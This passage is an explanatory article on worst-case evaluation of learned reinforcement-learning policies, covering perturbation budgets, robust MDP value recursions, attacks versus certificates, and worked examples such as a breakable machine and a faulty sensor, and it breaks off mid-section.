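# Testing learned policies against worst-case errors in dynamics, observations and costs

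## What is being tested, and what a perturbation budget is

Worst-case policy evaluation scores a finished decision rule, or policy, on the assumption that the model behind the score is wrong. The tester sets a limit on the model's errors, and the score is the policy's performance under the most harmful errors within that limit. The method is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Much of that learning happens in simulators, because trial and error on real robots, factories or patients is slow and sometimes dangerous. Developers usually report the policy's average performance in the same simulator, but the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, a position sensor may read five centimetres off, or a repair may cost more than assumed.

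Adding random noise to the simulator and remeasuring the average result is a far milder test than searching for worst-case errors. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with small perturbations computed to do harm, and found the computed ones about ten times as effective against learned policies. Random noise in an image of several thousand pixels rarely lines up with the few directions that change the policy's action.

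### The model, the policy and the nominal score

The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which dates from the late 1940s and 1950s and was first used for problems such as managing inventories. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, the transition probabilities, and the probability of starting in each state. At each time step, the decision-maker takes an action in the current state and receives a reward, and the system moves to a next state according to the transition probabilities. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

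A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the decision-maker observes, possibly with some randomness. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes an input such as a camera image and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. Testing begins after training ends, so the network's weights no longer change.

The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability, after each step, that the process ends. Returns differ from run to run because the transitions are random. The value of a policy in a state is its expected return over runs that start there.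 The nominal model is the unperturbed model or simulator in which developers normally compute that expectation.

A machine with two states, working and broken, is enough to show the calculation. The policy runs the machine when it works and orders a repair when it is broken. A working machine earns 1 per step and fails with probability 0.1. A broken one costs 0.2 per step, and each step of repair succeeds with probability 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9. The value of each state is the reward now plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state:

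V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(working) + 0.1 × V(broken)]

V(broken) = −0.2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(working) + 0.5 × V(broken)]

Collecting terms gives 0.19 × V(working) = 1 + 0.09 × V(broken) and 0.55 × V(broken) = −0.2 + 0.45 × V(working). The solution is V(working) = 8.3125 and V(broken) = 6.4375. A machine that never failed would be worth 10, so possible failures lower the value by about 1.7, and starting with a broken machine lowers it by another 1.875.

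The same calculation works for any finite number of states. If L is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and r is the vector of expected one-step rewards, the vector of values is (I − γL)⁻¹ r. Inverting I − γL takes a lot of computation when there are many states, and nobody can write down L for a policy that reads camera images, so testers estimate the value by averaging over simulated runs.

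A value is an average over random outcomes, so a single run can go badly even when the model is exactly right. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures how bad such runs are by averaging the returns over a stated worst fraction of runs. If ten runs return 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 3 and 1, the mean is 7 and the CVaR at the worst 20% is 2, the average of the last two. The worst-case value instead addresses errors in the model's probabilities. It is still an average over runs, but under the most harmful model rather than the nominal one. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) combine the two concerns by looking for the worst case of an exponential utility, which is roughly the mean return minus a penalty proportional to its variance.

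### Budgets for dynamics, observations and costs

A perturbation budget is the stated limit on how far the dynamics, observations or costs may depart from the nominal model. The uncertainty set contains every model the budget allows. Without a limit, the test would be pointless, because an adversary could choose a model in which the machine breaks at once and no repair ever works. Each source of error needs its own budget because the errors are measured in different units.

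An error in the dynamics is an error in a row of transition probabilities, and there is one row for each state and action. In the example, the row for a working machine is (0.9, 0.1), meaning it stays working with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1. One natural measure of error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows, or equivalently the amount of probability that has to move to turn one row into the other. The distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) is 0.1, so a budget of 0.1 lets the failure probability rise from 10% to 20%.

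The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. For a row p and a reference row q, it is the sum over next states of p × log(p/q). With p = (0.8, 0.2), q = (0.9, 0.1) and natural logarithms, the two terms are −0.094 and 0.139, which sum to 0.044. The tester sets a radius, say 0.05, and admits every row whose divergence from the nominal row is at most that. KL divergence is not symmetric, and exchanging p and q here gives 0.037. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, use the standard inequality that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. With a radius of 0.044, at most about 0.15 of the probability mass can therefore move.

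The choice of measure can determine whether a budget includes events that the nominal model treats as impossible. Suppose the machine could also be destroyed, and the nominal model gives that event probability zero. A total variation budget of 0.01 includes models in which destruction has a 1% chance. A KL budget with the nominal row as the reference q excludes all of these models, however large the radius, because the divergence is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under q. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* describes KL budgets with the arguments in either order. Its likelihood model uses the observed frequencies as p and the candidate row as q, so a 1% chance of an event never seen in the data adds only about 0.01 to the divergence. A tester who worries about events missing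 from the simulator should check which order the software uses.

An observation budget is a distance in the sensor's units. Zhang and colleagues write it as a set B(s), which contains every reading the policy might receive when the true state is s. In their example, a car plans its route from a satellite position. The physics still proceeds from the car's true position, but the policy steers by the reported one and may hit a wall. The budget would be in metres. For images, the budget is a change in brightness, and it must specify whether the limit applies to each pixel or to the total over the picture, since the same total can be spread into an invisible haze or concentrated in a few glaring pixels. Li and colleagues instead limit the combined size of the perturbations over an entire run, so a large error at one step leaves less of the budget for the other steps.

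Cost budgets are in money, or in whatever unit the reward has. If the repair bill of 0.2 per step might really be as high as 0.3, the budget is 0.1 per step. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses two separate "robustness budgets" of this sort around a nominal model, one for the transitions and one for the rewards. The benchmark suite *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) distinguishes errors in the reward reported to the learner from errors in the reward function itself. Errors in the reported reward matter a great deal during training. A finished policy no longer learns from its rewards, so these errors do not change its behaviour unless the reward is one of its inputs. The error that matters in evaluation is therefore the one in what the run actually cost.

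*Robust Gymnasium* also perturbs the action between the policy's choice and its execution, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists five sources of shift: the starting state, the observations, the way the policy is implemented, the transitions and the rewards. According to the taxonomy, a test supports claims of robustness only for the sources and conditions that the tester varied. A source that a test leaves out has a budget of zero, even if the tester did not mean to claim that it is free of error. *CORE-RL* (2026) sets explicit budgets for two sources, evaluating finished policies on a navigation task at every pairing of a state budget and an action budget, each set to 0, 0.03 or 0.06, with 10,000 episodes per pairing.

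### Evaluating a policy, as opposed to searching for one

Write R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π in model P, and 𝒫 for the uncertainty set. Evaluation of a fixed policy is a single minimisation:

worst-case value of π = minimum of R(π, P) over all P in 𝒫

Min-max optimisation puts a second search around the first, to find the policy π whose worst-case value is highest. (With rewards in place of costs, this is strictly a max-min problem, but it is still called min-max.) Most of the literature on robust decision-making aims to find such a policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, is typical. It builds a confidence region for the unknown parameters from past observations, then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

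An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how the ordinary score and the worst-case score can rank policies differently. From a start state, one of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with no reward. The system then returns to the start. The uncertainty set contains two models. In model A the first action leads to the good state, and in model B the second action does. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that always takes the first action has a value of 4.74 in model A and 0 in model B, so its worst-case value is 0. A policy that chooses by a fair coin toss each time has a value of 2.37 in both. If A is the nominal model, the first policy has the higher ordinary score but the lower worst-case score.

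That is all there is to evaluation here: two values for each policy, and the smaller one counts. The search for the best policy turns out to be much stranger. No policy that looks only at the current state can beat the coin. A policy with a memory can. It tosses the coin once, sees which state follows, and then sticks with the action or switches for good, which secures a value of 4.29 in either model. Grand-Clément uses the case to prove that an optimal robust policy may have to depend on the history of the run, something that never happens when the model is known. (The trick relies on the model staying the same throughout the run. If nature could swap A and B at every step, there would be nothing to learn.)

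Worst-case evaluation is useful even without a search for a better policy, provided the candidate policies already exist. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point to earlier work that compared the worst-case costs of two existing screening guidelines for colorectal cancer. That comparison required only the inner minimisation, because it did not involve designing a new guideline. A buyer choosing between two controllers is in the same position, as is a safety reviewer who has the weights of a trained network but cannot retrain it.

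Evaluating a fixed policy can have an answer even when searching for the best policy does not. Grand-Clément shows that when the uncertainty set is closed and bounded, every policy has a worst-case model that attains the minimum. For observation errors, Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case value of a fixed policy is well defined and that a repeated calculation converges to it. They also prove that there may be no single memoryless policy that is best in every state.

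Evaluation is still hard, and Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that most of the difficulty of robust decision-making lies in the inner minimisation. This minimisation is NP-hard for uncertainty sets of arbitrary shape, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. It becomes tractable when the set is rectangular, meaning that the error in one state, or state-action pair, does not restrict the error in another.

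### Attacks, certificates and the gap between them

When testers cannot compute the worst-case value exactly, they bound it from above and below. The worst-case value is the minimum over all models in the uncertainty set, so the policy's value in any one of them is an upper bound. An attacker is a procedure that searches the budget for harmful perturbations, and each one it finds gives such an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push the value below a certain figure, which is therefore a lower bound.

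Suppose the machine's two rows of probabilities may each be off by 0.1 of probability mass, while the observations and costs are exact. One attack raises the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the repair probabilities unchanged. Solving the two equations again lowers the value of a working machine from 8.31 to 7.04, so the worst-case value is at most 7.04. No step can cost more than 0.2, whatever the probabilities are, which gives a certificate that the return never falls below −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2. The worst-case value is therefore between −2 and 7.04.

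That bracket is very wide, but it still settles some questions. If the owner requires a value of 7.5, the policy fails, because the attack is a model within the budget under which the policy's value is lower than that. If the owner only needs to know that losses will not exceed 3, the certificate is enough. A requirement of 5 stays undecided until someone finds a stronger attack or proves a tighter bound. The current attack has not changed the repair row, so it still has unused budget.

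A weak attacker leaves the upper bound close to the nominal value, which makes a fragile policy look sound. Li and colleagues give this as the reason to want certificates, because researchers propose a defence, others adapt their attacks to it, and a proven bound ends the cycle. A weak proof, however, can put the lower bound so low that a sound policy looks hopeless. Li and colleagues' certificate also applies only to a "smoothed" version of the policy, which adds random Gaussian noise to its input before it acts, so the guarantee does not carry over to the original network.

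Papers differ in whether they score a policy by value or by loss, and in what they call a certificate. When the score is a loss, the upper and lower bounds swap. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) measures regret, the amount by which a reference controller would have done better in the same scenario, so the worst scenario it finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret. The paper calls this bound a "certificate value", although in the sense used above it is the result of an attack. *CORE-RL* issues "reliability certificates" that are statistical upper limits on a failure rate, calculated from simulated episodes. These limits apply to the kind of perturbation that occurred in the episodes and are not proofs about every perturbation the budget allows.

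### Origins

These ideas come from three lines of work. The oldest is robust control, which developed in the late 1970s. Engineers stopped treating the model of an aircraft or a chemical plant as exact. They quantified its possible error and designed feedback controllers that would maintain their performance as long as the error stayed within that limit.

Operations researchers came to the same problem through statistics. They estimate the transition probabilities of an MDP from records, and small errors in the estimates can make a policy that looks optimal perform badly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, traces attempts to deal with this back to Satia and Lave in 1973, who confined the transition matrix to a polytope but did not explain how to construct it from data. Iyengar defined the value of a policy as its minimum expected reward over a set of models, and named rectangularity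 as the property that allows dynamic programming to still work. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently reached closely related results, using KL budgets derived from data and almost no extra computation. Their paper gives one recursion for finding the best policy and another for the effect of uncertainty on a given policy. The journal versions of both works appeared in 2005, Iyengar's in *Mathematics of Operations Research*, and the field of robust MDPs dates from them.

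The third line of work came from deep learning. Researchers had found that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested whether the same held for networks that choose actions. They trained policies for four Atari games with three learning algorithms, froze them, and altered the screen images during play. Their method uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel to find the harmful direction, then changes every pixel by the full budget in that direction. In many cases a budget of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more, even though a change that small disappears when the image is stored in the ordinary 8-bit format. When the same total budget was concentrated on a few pixels, the best attack on a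 policy for the game Pong was to add a false ball below the real one.

Huang and colleagues averaged each score over only ten games. Their attack is a quick approximation, so their scores are upper bounds on the worst-case score, and probably loose ones. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues connected this line of research to the older one by writing the observation attack as a modified Markov decision process, in which the set of allowed readings B(s) replaces the set of allowed transition probabilities.

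## Errors in the dynamics

For the machine that breaks and gets repaired, an attack and a crude certificate placed the worst-case value between −2 and 7.04. If only the transition probabilities may be wrong, and an error in one row does not restrict the error in another, a short calculation gives the exact worst-case value. When 0.1 of the probability mass in each row can move, the worst-case value is 6.625, so an owner who requires a value of at least 5 can accept the policy.

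### The evaluation recursion

To allow for errors in the dynamics, the tester keeps the ordinary value equation but replaces the nominal next-state distribution with the least favourable one in the budget. If the policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the worst-case value U satisfies

U(s) = sum over a of π(a|s) × [r(s, a) + γ × (minimum over allowed rows p of the sum over s′ of p(s′) × U(s′))]

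U appears on both sides of the equation, so the tester solves it iteratively. The tester starts with any guess for U, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next guess, repeating until the values stop changing.

For the machine, the nominal values 8.3125 (working) and 6.4375 (broken) are a convenient first guess. A working machine is worth more than a broken one, so the least favourable row in either state moves 0.1 of probability mass towards "broken". The failure probability becomes 0.2 and the chance of a successful repair becomes 0.4. The first pass gives

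U(working) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 8.3125 + 0.2 × 6.4375) = 8.144

U(broken) = −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 8.3125 + 0.6 × 6.4375) = 6.269

The first pass lowers both values by 0.169. Each later pass lowers them by nine tenths of the previous drop, so the second lowers them by 0.152 and the third by 0.137. The drops add up to 1.6875, which leaves 6.625 for a working machine and 4.75 for a broken one. After 49 passes the values are within 0.01 of these limits.

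Suppose a smaller budget treats the repair probabilities as exact and lets only the failure probability rise, by at most 0.05. The worst model then has a failure probability of 0.15, and the value of a working machine falls from 8.3125 to about 7.635.

The passes converge to the same limit from every starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their expected values under any one row also differ by at most d, because an expected value is a weighted average. The same is true of their minima over the allowed rows. Discounting multiplies the difference by γ, so each pass shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was.

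This limit, U, is the worst-case value for two reasons. First, no allowed model has a lower value, because every model uses an allowed row in each state and the recursion takes the minimum over those rows. Second, the allowed model made up of the minimising row from each state has value U, because its ordinary value equation is the recursion at the limit.

The second step works only if the collected rows form a model inside the uncertainty set, which rectangularity guarantees. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own list of allowed rows, and any combination of one row from each list is an allowed model. The looser s-rectangular set keeps the states separate but may link the errors of different actions in the same state, for example by giving them a common budget. The minimum in the recursion then goes outside the sum over actions. Grand-Clément's notes, *Robust Markov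 Decision Processes*, give a visual check for s-rectangularity: in a diagram of the model, no uncertain parameter should appear on the arrows out of two different states.

The number of passes grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 needs about ten times as many as 0.9. Without discounting, the score is usually the average reward per step. The nominal machine works five sixths of the time and earns 0.8 per step on average. In the worst model that moves 0.1 of the probability mass in each row, it works two thirds of the time and earns 0.6. The convergence argument above does not apply to average reward, because there is no γ to shrink the differences. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that researchers have a recursion of this kind for average reward only in "unichain" problems, where the system always settles into a single group of recurring states.

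### Finding the least favourable row

In every state, each pass has to solve a small minimisation to find the allowed row with the lowest expected score. The score of a possible next state is its value, and it also includes the reward if the reward depends on the next state.

With a total variation budget of ε, the tester sorts the next states by score and moves ε of probability mass from those with the highest scores to the one with the lowest. Suppose three next states have scores 10, 8 and 3 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the expected score is 6.9. With a budget of 0.3, the tester moves all 0.2 from the best state and 0.1 from the second to the worst. The probabilities become 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the expected score falls to 5.0. No other use of the budget lowers the expected score more, because moving one unit of mass lowers it by the difference between the two states' scores,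 and that difference is largest between the highest and lowest scores.

In large models, the state with the lowest score may be a catastrophe unrelated to the current state, and a total variation set lets this solution move probability mass there. Even a budget of 0.01 per step allows a 1% chance of catastrophe at every step, which amounts to 63% over a hundred steps. Testers can prevent this by listing the next states that are physically possible from each state and letting mass move only among those.

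Under a KL budget with the nominal row as its reference, the least favourable row multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−score/λ), which leaves zeros at zero, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A smaller λ tilts the row further towards bad outcomes, and the tester lowers λ until the divergence reaches the permitted radius. (The same minimum also has a one-variable formula that needs only samples from the nominal model.)

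The two kinds of budget are hard to compare because a KL radius allows more movement in some rows than in others. A radius of 0.0444 allows the machine's failure probability to rise from 0.1 to 0.2. In the broken state, where the nominal row is an even split, the same radius allows the probability of a successful repair to fall from 0.5 to about 0.35. The worst-case value of a working machine is 6.38 under this radius, compared with 6.625 when both rows may move by 0.1.

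A third measure, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far probability mass moves as well as how much of it moves. It is the smallest total of mass times distance needed to turn one row into the other, so the tester needs a distance between states. Suppose a robot's next position is nominally two metres from the edge of a platform. A total variation budget of 0.01 allows a 1% chance that it goes over the edge. A Wasserstein budget of 0.01 metres allows at most a 0.5% chance, because the mass must move two metres. Finding the least favourable row is a linear program, and the solution uses the budget on the moves that reduce value the most per metre. The Wasserstein distance suits errors in position or speed, where small errors are much more plausible than large ones.

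### A fixed wrong model, or one that keeps changing

An error in the dynamics can stay constant or vary during a run. If an engineer has mismeasured the friction of a floor, the error is the same throughout the run, but a gust of wind may come from a different side each time. Varying errors seem worse, because an attacker who can choose a new row at every visit has more options than one who must choose a single model in advance.

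If the set is rectangular and the policy has no memory, the attacker gains nothing from the extra options. The attacker's problem is then a Markov decision process with the same states, in which the actions in each state are the allowed rows and the aim is to minimise the policy's return. Such a process, with a known model, has an optimal strategy that always takes the same action in the same state, so the attacker needs only one fixed row per state to minimise the return. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove this result for infinite discounted runs and extend it to some convex sets that are not rectangular.

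The equality can fail when a policy has memory. In Grand-Clément's example with models A and B, the policy that tosses a coin only once and remembers the outcome has a worst-case value of 4.29 if the model stays fixed. If the attacker can switch models at each visit after seeing the history, every action after the first toss leads to the bad state and the value drops to 0.45. The memoryless policy that tosses a coin at every visit gets 2.37 in both cases. Many learned policies have some memory, such as a recurrent network or a stack of recent camera frames, and for these a tester first has to decide whether a fixed or a changing model is realistic.

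In runs with a fixed number of steps, the least favourable row can depend on how many steps remain. A state that leads slowly to a large reward may be the best one early in a run, but near the end there is no time to collect that reward, and a state with a small immediate reward is better. The recursion therefore returns the worst case for a model that may change with time, and a single fixed model might do less harm. The argument also does not cover budgets that limit the total error over a run, because the error an attacker can still introduce depends on how much it has already introduced.

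### When errors in different states are linked

Suppose an audit of the machine's records shows that the two probabilities are off by at most 0.1 in total. The failure probability may be 0.2, or the chance of a successful repair may be 0.4, or each may be off by 0.05, but they cannot both be off by 0.1. The set of possible probabilities is not rectangular, because the error in one row limits the possible error in the other.

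In the worst fixed model in this set, the whole error is in the failure probability, and a working machine is worth 7.04. The value is 8.04 if the whole error is in the repair probability and 7.47 if the error is split evenly. The recursion uses a failure probability of 0.2 in the working state and a repair probability of 0.4 in the broken state, and it converges to 6.625. No fixed model in the set produces this value, which is correct only if the error can switch from one row to the other as the machine changes state.

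The recursion still gives a valid, though possibly loose, certificate in such cases, because its limit is never above the true worst-case value. It computes the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains the real one, and a larger set cannot have a higher minimum. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the recursion is exact for all rewards, discount factors, starting states and memoryless policies only if, for each choice of these, a single model in the set is the worst in every state at once. Among closed, bounded and convex sets, only the rectangular ones have this property.

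Linked errors are common in practice, partly for statistical reasons. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that with plenty of data, the smallest confidence regions for a whole transition model are ellipsoids around the estimate. An ellipsoid links all the rows, because a large error in one leaves less room for errors in the rest. The tester can enclose the ellipsoid in a rectangular set, but in high dimensions the corners of that set are far outside the ellipsoid. If a hundred independent quantities are uncertain by similar amounts, the ellipsoid is roughly a ball, and each corner is about ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A worst-case search will pick the corner where every estimate is wrong in the harmful direction by its full margin.

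Improving on the enclosing box can be very hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that evaluating one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is a polyhedron (a set defined by linear inequalities). A strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

Grand-Clément's notes adapt a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that shows where the difficulty comes from. In the example, one-way roads join five towns. The policy has only one action, and a model assigns probabilities to the roads out of each town. A traveller starts in the home town and earns a reward of 1 for each time step spent there and 0 elsewhere. The most harmful model keeps the traveller away from home for as long as possible.

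So far the rows are independent, and the recursion would work. Requiring the probabilities on the roads into each town to sum to 1 as well adds linear equations that tie the rows together. It also implies that the average time between visits home is at most five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value can then be no lower than 1/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.44, and a model attains this figure only if the traveller comes home after exactly five steps every time. Such a model exists only when the map contains a round trip that visits every town once. A fast method for computing the worst-case value could therefore be used to tell whether a large map has such a round trip, which is a famous problem with no known fast solution.

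The theorem rules out a method that is fast for every polyhedron, but there are slower methods and approximate ones. Li, Kuhn and Sutter search the set by projected Langevin dynamics, which at each step changes the model in the direction that lowers the policy's value and adds random noise to escape local minima. This method finds the true worst case but is slow. They also give a faster method without the noise, but its answer may be off by an amount that depends on how far the set is from being rectangular.

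### Factor models and the screening study

A factor model links the rows and keeps the calculation easy. Each row is a weighted average of a few basic distributions, called factors. The weights are known, but the factors are uncertain, and each can be wrong independently of the others. An error in one factor changes every row that gives it positive weight.

Goh, Bayati and colleagues introduced this model in *Data uncertainty in Markov chains* (2018), which compared two colorectal cancer screening guidelines by their worst-case costs.

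Two policies with the same worst-case value may perform very differently in the true model, because each may have a different worst model. With models A and B, always taking the first action and always taking the second both have a worst-case value of 0, but in either model one of these policies has a value of 4.74 and the other has a value of 0. To bound the difference between two policies, a tester has to evaluate both in the same model and search for the model that makes the difference largest.

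Evaluating a policy under a factor model takes one more step per pass than the basic recursion. Given the current state values, the tester finds the least favourable version of each factor and then combines the factors with the known weights to get the rows. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, prove that this procedure converges to the worst-case value in polynomial time. They developed the model as a less pessimistic alternative to sets that treat each state separately, and tested it on two small problems.

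The first problem is maintaining a machine with eight stages of wear and two repair states, where the decision-maker can repair it or do nothing. Each step earns 20 in the first seven stages, 0 in the last, 18 in a normal repair and 10 in a long one, and the discount factor is 0.8. The second problem is choosing among three drug dosages for a patient, with five health states, a death state and a discount factor of 0.95. In each problem, Goyal and Grand-Clement found the best policy for the nominal model, scaled its nominal value to 100, and computed its worst-case value under a factor model and under an s-rectangular set. The parameter τ is the maximum change allowed in any single probability in the s-rectangular set, or in any entry of a factor in the factor model.

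| Problem | τ | Worst case, factor model | Worst case, s-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.05 | 94.40 | 91.74 |
| Machine | 0.07 | 92.21 | 88.56 |
| Machine | 0.09 | 90.04 | 85.46 |
| Patient | 0.05 | 50.26 | 45.75 |
| Patient | 0.07 | 41.74 | 37.37 |
| Patient | 0.09 | 35.63 | 31.51 |

The factor model gives the higher worst case every time, and Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that it is less conservative. But their two sets also differ in size. In the machine problem, the absolute changes to the entries of a factor can add up to at most √10 × τ, or about 3.16τ. In the s-rectangular set, the limit is √20 × τ, or about 4.47τ, shared between the two rows of a state, one for each action. The policy under test always takes the same action in a given state, so only that action's row affects its value. The attacker can use the full 4.47τ on that row, which can therefore change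 1.41 times as much as under the factor model.

The losses differ by almost the same ratio. At τ = 0.05 the policy loses 5.60 points under the factor model and 8.26 under the s-rectangular set, a ratio of 1.48. At τ = 0.09 the ratio is 1.46. For small errors the loss grows roughly in proportion to the budget, so the larger budget probably explains most of the gap.

A later theorem also makes it unlikely that the links between rows explain the gap. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a factor model has the same worst case as the rectangular set obtained by removing all the links, provided the rewards do not depend on the next state. Every row then has the same list of next-state values, so the version of a factor that does the most harm in one row also does the most harm in every other row that uses it. Forcing the rows to share that version does not reduce the harm the attacker can do.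 The rewards in both of these problems satisfy the condition, so the difference between the two columns of the table must come from how far, and in which directions, each row can move by itself.

The patient problem suggests that the directions matter too. With three actions, the s-rectangular set lets the relevant row change 1.73 times as much as the factor model does, but at τ = 0.05 the loss is only 1.09 times as large. This is probably because both sets cap the change in any single entry, so the probability of death can rise by at most τ. Once the attacker reaches that cap, the rest of the budget can only go to less harmful changes. Two budgets with very different totals can therefore give similar worst-case losses if they put the same limit on the most dangerous transition.

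The same τ also reduces the patient's value more than the machine's. An error of at most 0.05 per entry reduces the machine's value by 6 to 8% and the patient's by about half. The patient's value falls more because death is permanent, whereas the machine can recover from a bad transition, and because the patient problem's higher discount factor gives more weight to lost future rewards.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also drew 10,000 random models in which no probability differed from its nominal value by more than 0.05. The machine policy averaged 98.46 over these models. Its worst case in the s-rectangular set, which also changes no probability by more than 0.05, was 91.74. Random errors mostly cancel out, so testing only on random models would have put the loss at about 1.5 points instead of 8.3.

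### When the model is a simulator

The recursion needs a table of transition probabilities, but many simulators only produce a next state when given a state and an action. If the tester can reset the simulator to any state, the obvious approach is to sample next states from each state, use the observed frequencies as the nominal rows, and run the recursion on those.

Estimating the row from few samples gives a worst-case value that is too high on average. In the example with three next states scoring 10, 8 and 3, the correct worst-case expectation with a budget of 0.3 is 5.0. If the tester draws only one sample, the estimated row puts all its mass on a single next state, and the attack moves 0.3 of that mass to the worst state. Averaged over the possible samples, the result is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6.9 = 5.73, where 6.9 is the expected score under the true row. The result is too high because the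 attack on the true row takes mass only from the best outcomes, while with one sample it has to take mass from whichever outcome was drawn, which lowers the expectation less. More samples shrink the bias. A tester can check for it by doubling the number of samples and seeing whether the worst-case value keeps falling.

The policies that people most want to test often act on camera images or dozens of joint angles, which give far too many states to sample one by one. The tester can instead vary a few physical parameters of the simulator, such as friction, payload and motor strength, each within a stated range. Each setting gives a complete model, in which the tester runs the policy to estimate its value. Li, Kuhn and Sutter use sets of models of this form, in which a short list of parameters determines all the transition probabilities. The parameters can also encode knowledge about the system,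 for example that some transitions are impossible or that several have the same probability.

Such a set is almost never rectangular, since friction affects every state in which something touches the floor. Ignoring this link between states can greatly overstate the worst case. Suppose a parcel crosses two conveyor belts made of the same material and is damaged only if it slides on the first and sticks on the second. If the probability of sliding on each belt is p, the probability of damage is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, at p = 0.5. A rectangular set allows any p on each belt separately, so it includes the case where parcels always slide on the first belt and always stick on the second, which makes damage certain.

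The parcel example also shows that tests need to include settings from the middle of the range. Nothing gets damaged at p = 0 or p = 1, so a tester who tried only the most and least slippery belts would find no damage.

A full grid over three parameters with ten values each has 1,000 settings, which takes a million runs at 1,000 runs per setting. With ten parameters, the grid has ten billion settings, so testers have to sample settings at random or use an optimiser that concentrates on the harmful regions. The worst setting they find gives only an upper bound on the worst-case value, because they may have missed a worse setting.

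The lowest of many noisy estimates is also too low. If all 1,000 settings had the same true value and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate would be about 0.32 below the true value by chance. Rerunning the policy at the worst setting with fresh random seeds and reporting the value from the new runs corrects this and takes little compute.

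## Errors in the observations

A faulty sensor does not change how the machine behaves. The machine still fails with probability 0.1 and a repair still works half the time, but the policy may order repairs for a working machine or try to run a broken one. Sensor errors cause harm only through the policy's actions, so the worst case depends on how the policy responds to incorrect readings.

### Evaluating a policy that acts on false readings

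Zhang and colleagues call their model of this situation a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a true state s. The attacker, who knows s and the policy, picks a reading ŝ from the allowed set B(s), and the policy chooses its action as if ŝ were true. The reward and the next state then depend on that action and on s, with the nominal transition probabilities. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value U satisfies

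U(s) = minimum over readings ŝ in B(s) of the sum over a of π(a|ŝ) × [r(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of p(s′|s, a) × U(s′)]

The tester solves this with repeated passes, as for errors in the dynamics, and the passes converge for the same reason. Each pass now takes the minimum over readings instead of rows of probabilities. This attacker can only cause actions that the policy would take at some allowed reading, so it cannot harm a policy that ignores its input.

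The usual model of noisy sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, requires a known probability for each reading in each state. For a worst-case test, the tester needs only a list of the possible readings in each state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is an ordinary decision problem. Its states are the true states, its actions are the allowed readings, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. As with errors in the dynamics, the strongest attacker therefore gains nothing from randomising or remembering earlier steps. Any method that learns policies can also learn attacks, which is how trained attackers are produced.

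The result assumes that the policy acts only on the current reading. If a policy uses the last four camera frames, a false frame affects its actions for three more steps, so the state in the attacker's decision problem has to include those frames.

### The machine with a faulty sensor

After a false alarm, the policy orders a needless repair, which costs 0.2 and stops production for a step but leaves the machine in working order. When a fault goes unnoticed, the policy tries to run a broken machine, which earns nothing and stays broken.

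An attacker who can falsify every reading can sometimes do more harm by showing the policy the truth than by making it err at every step. If the attacker falsifies every reading, a working machine loses 0.2 per step forever and is worth −2, while a broken one earns nothing and is worth 0. If the attacker instead shows the truth while the machine is broken, the policy pays for repairs until the machine works, and false alarms then make it keep paying. Every step costs 0.2, so the value is −2 in both states.

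A more realistic budget lets the attacker replace the reading with probability 0.1 per step. The right-hand side of the recursion becomes nine tenths of the result with the true reading plus one tenth of the result with the most harmful one:

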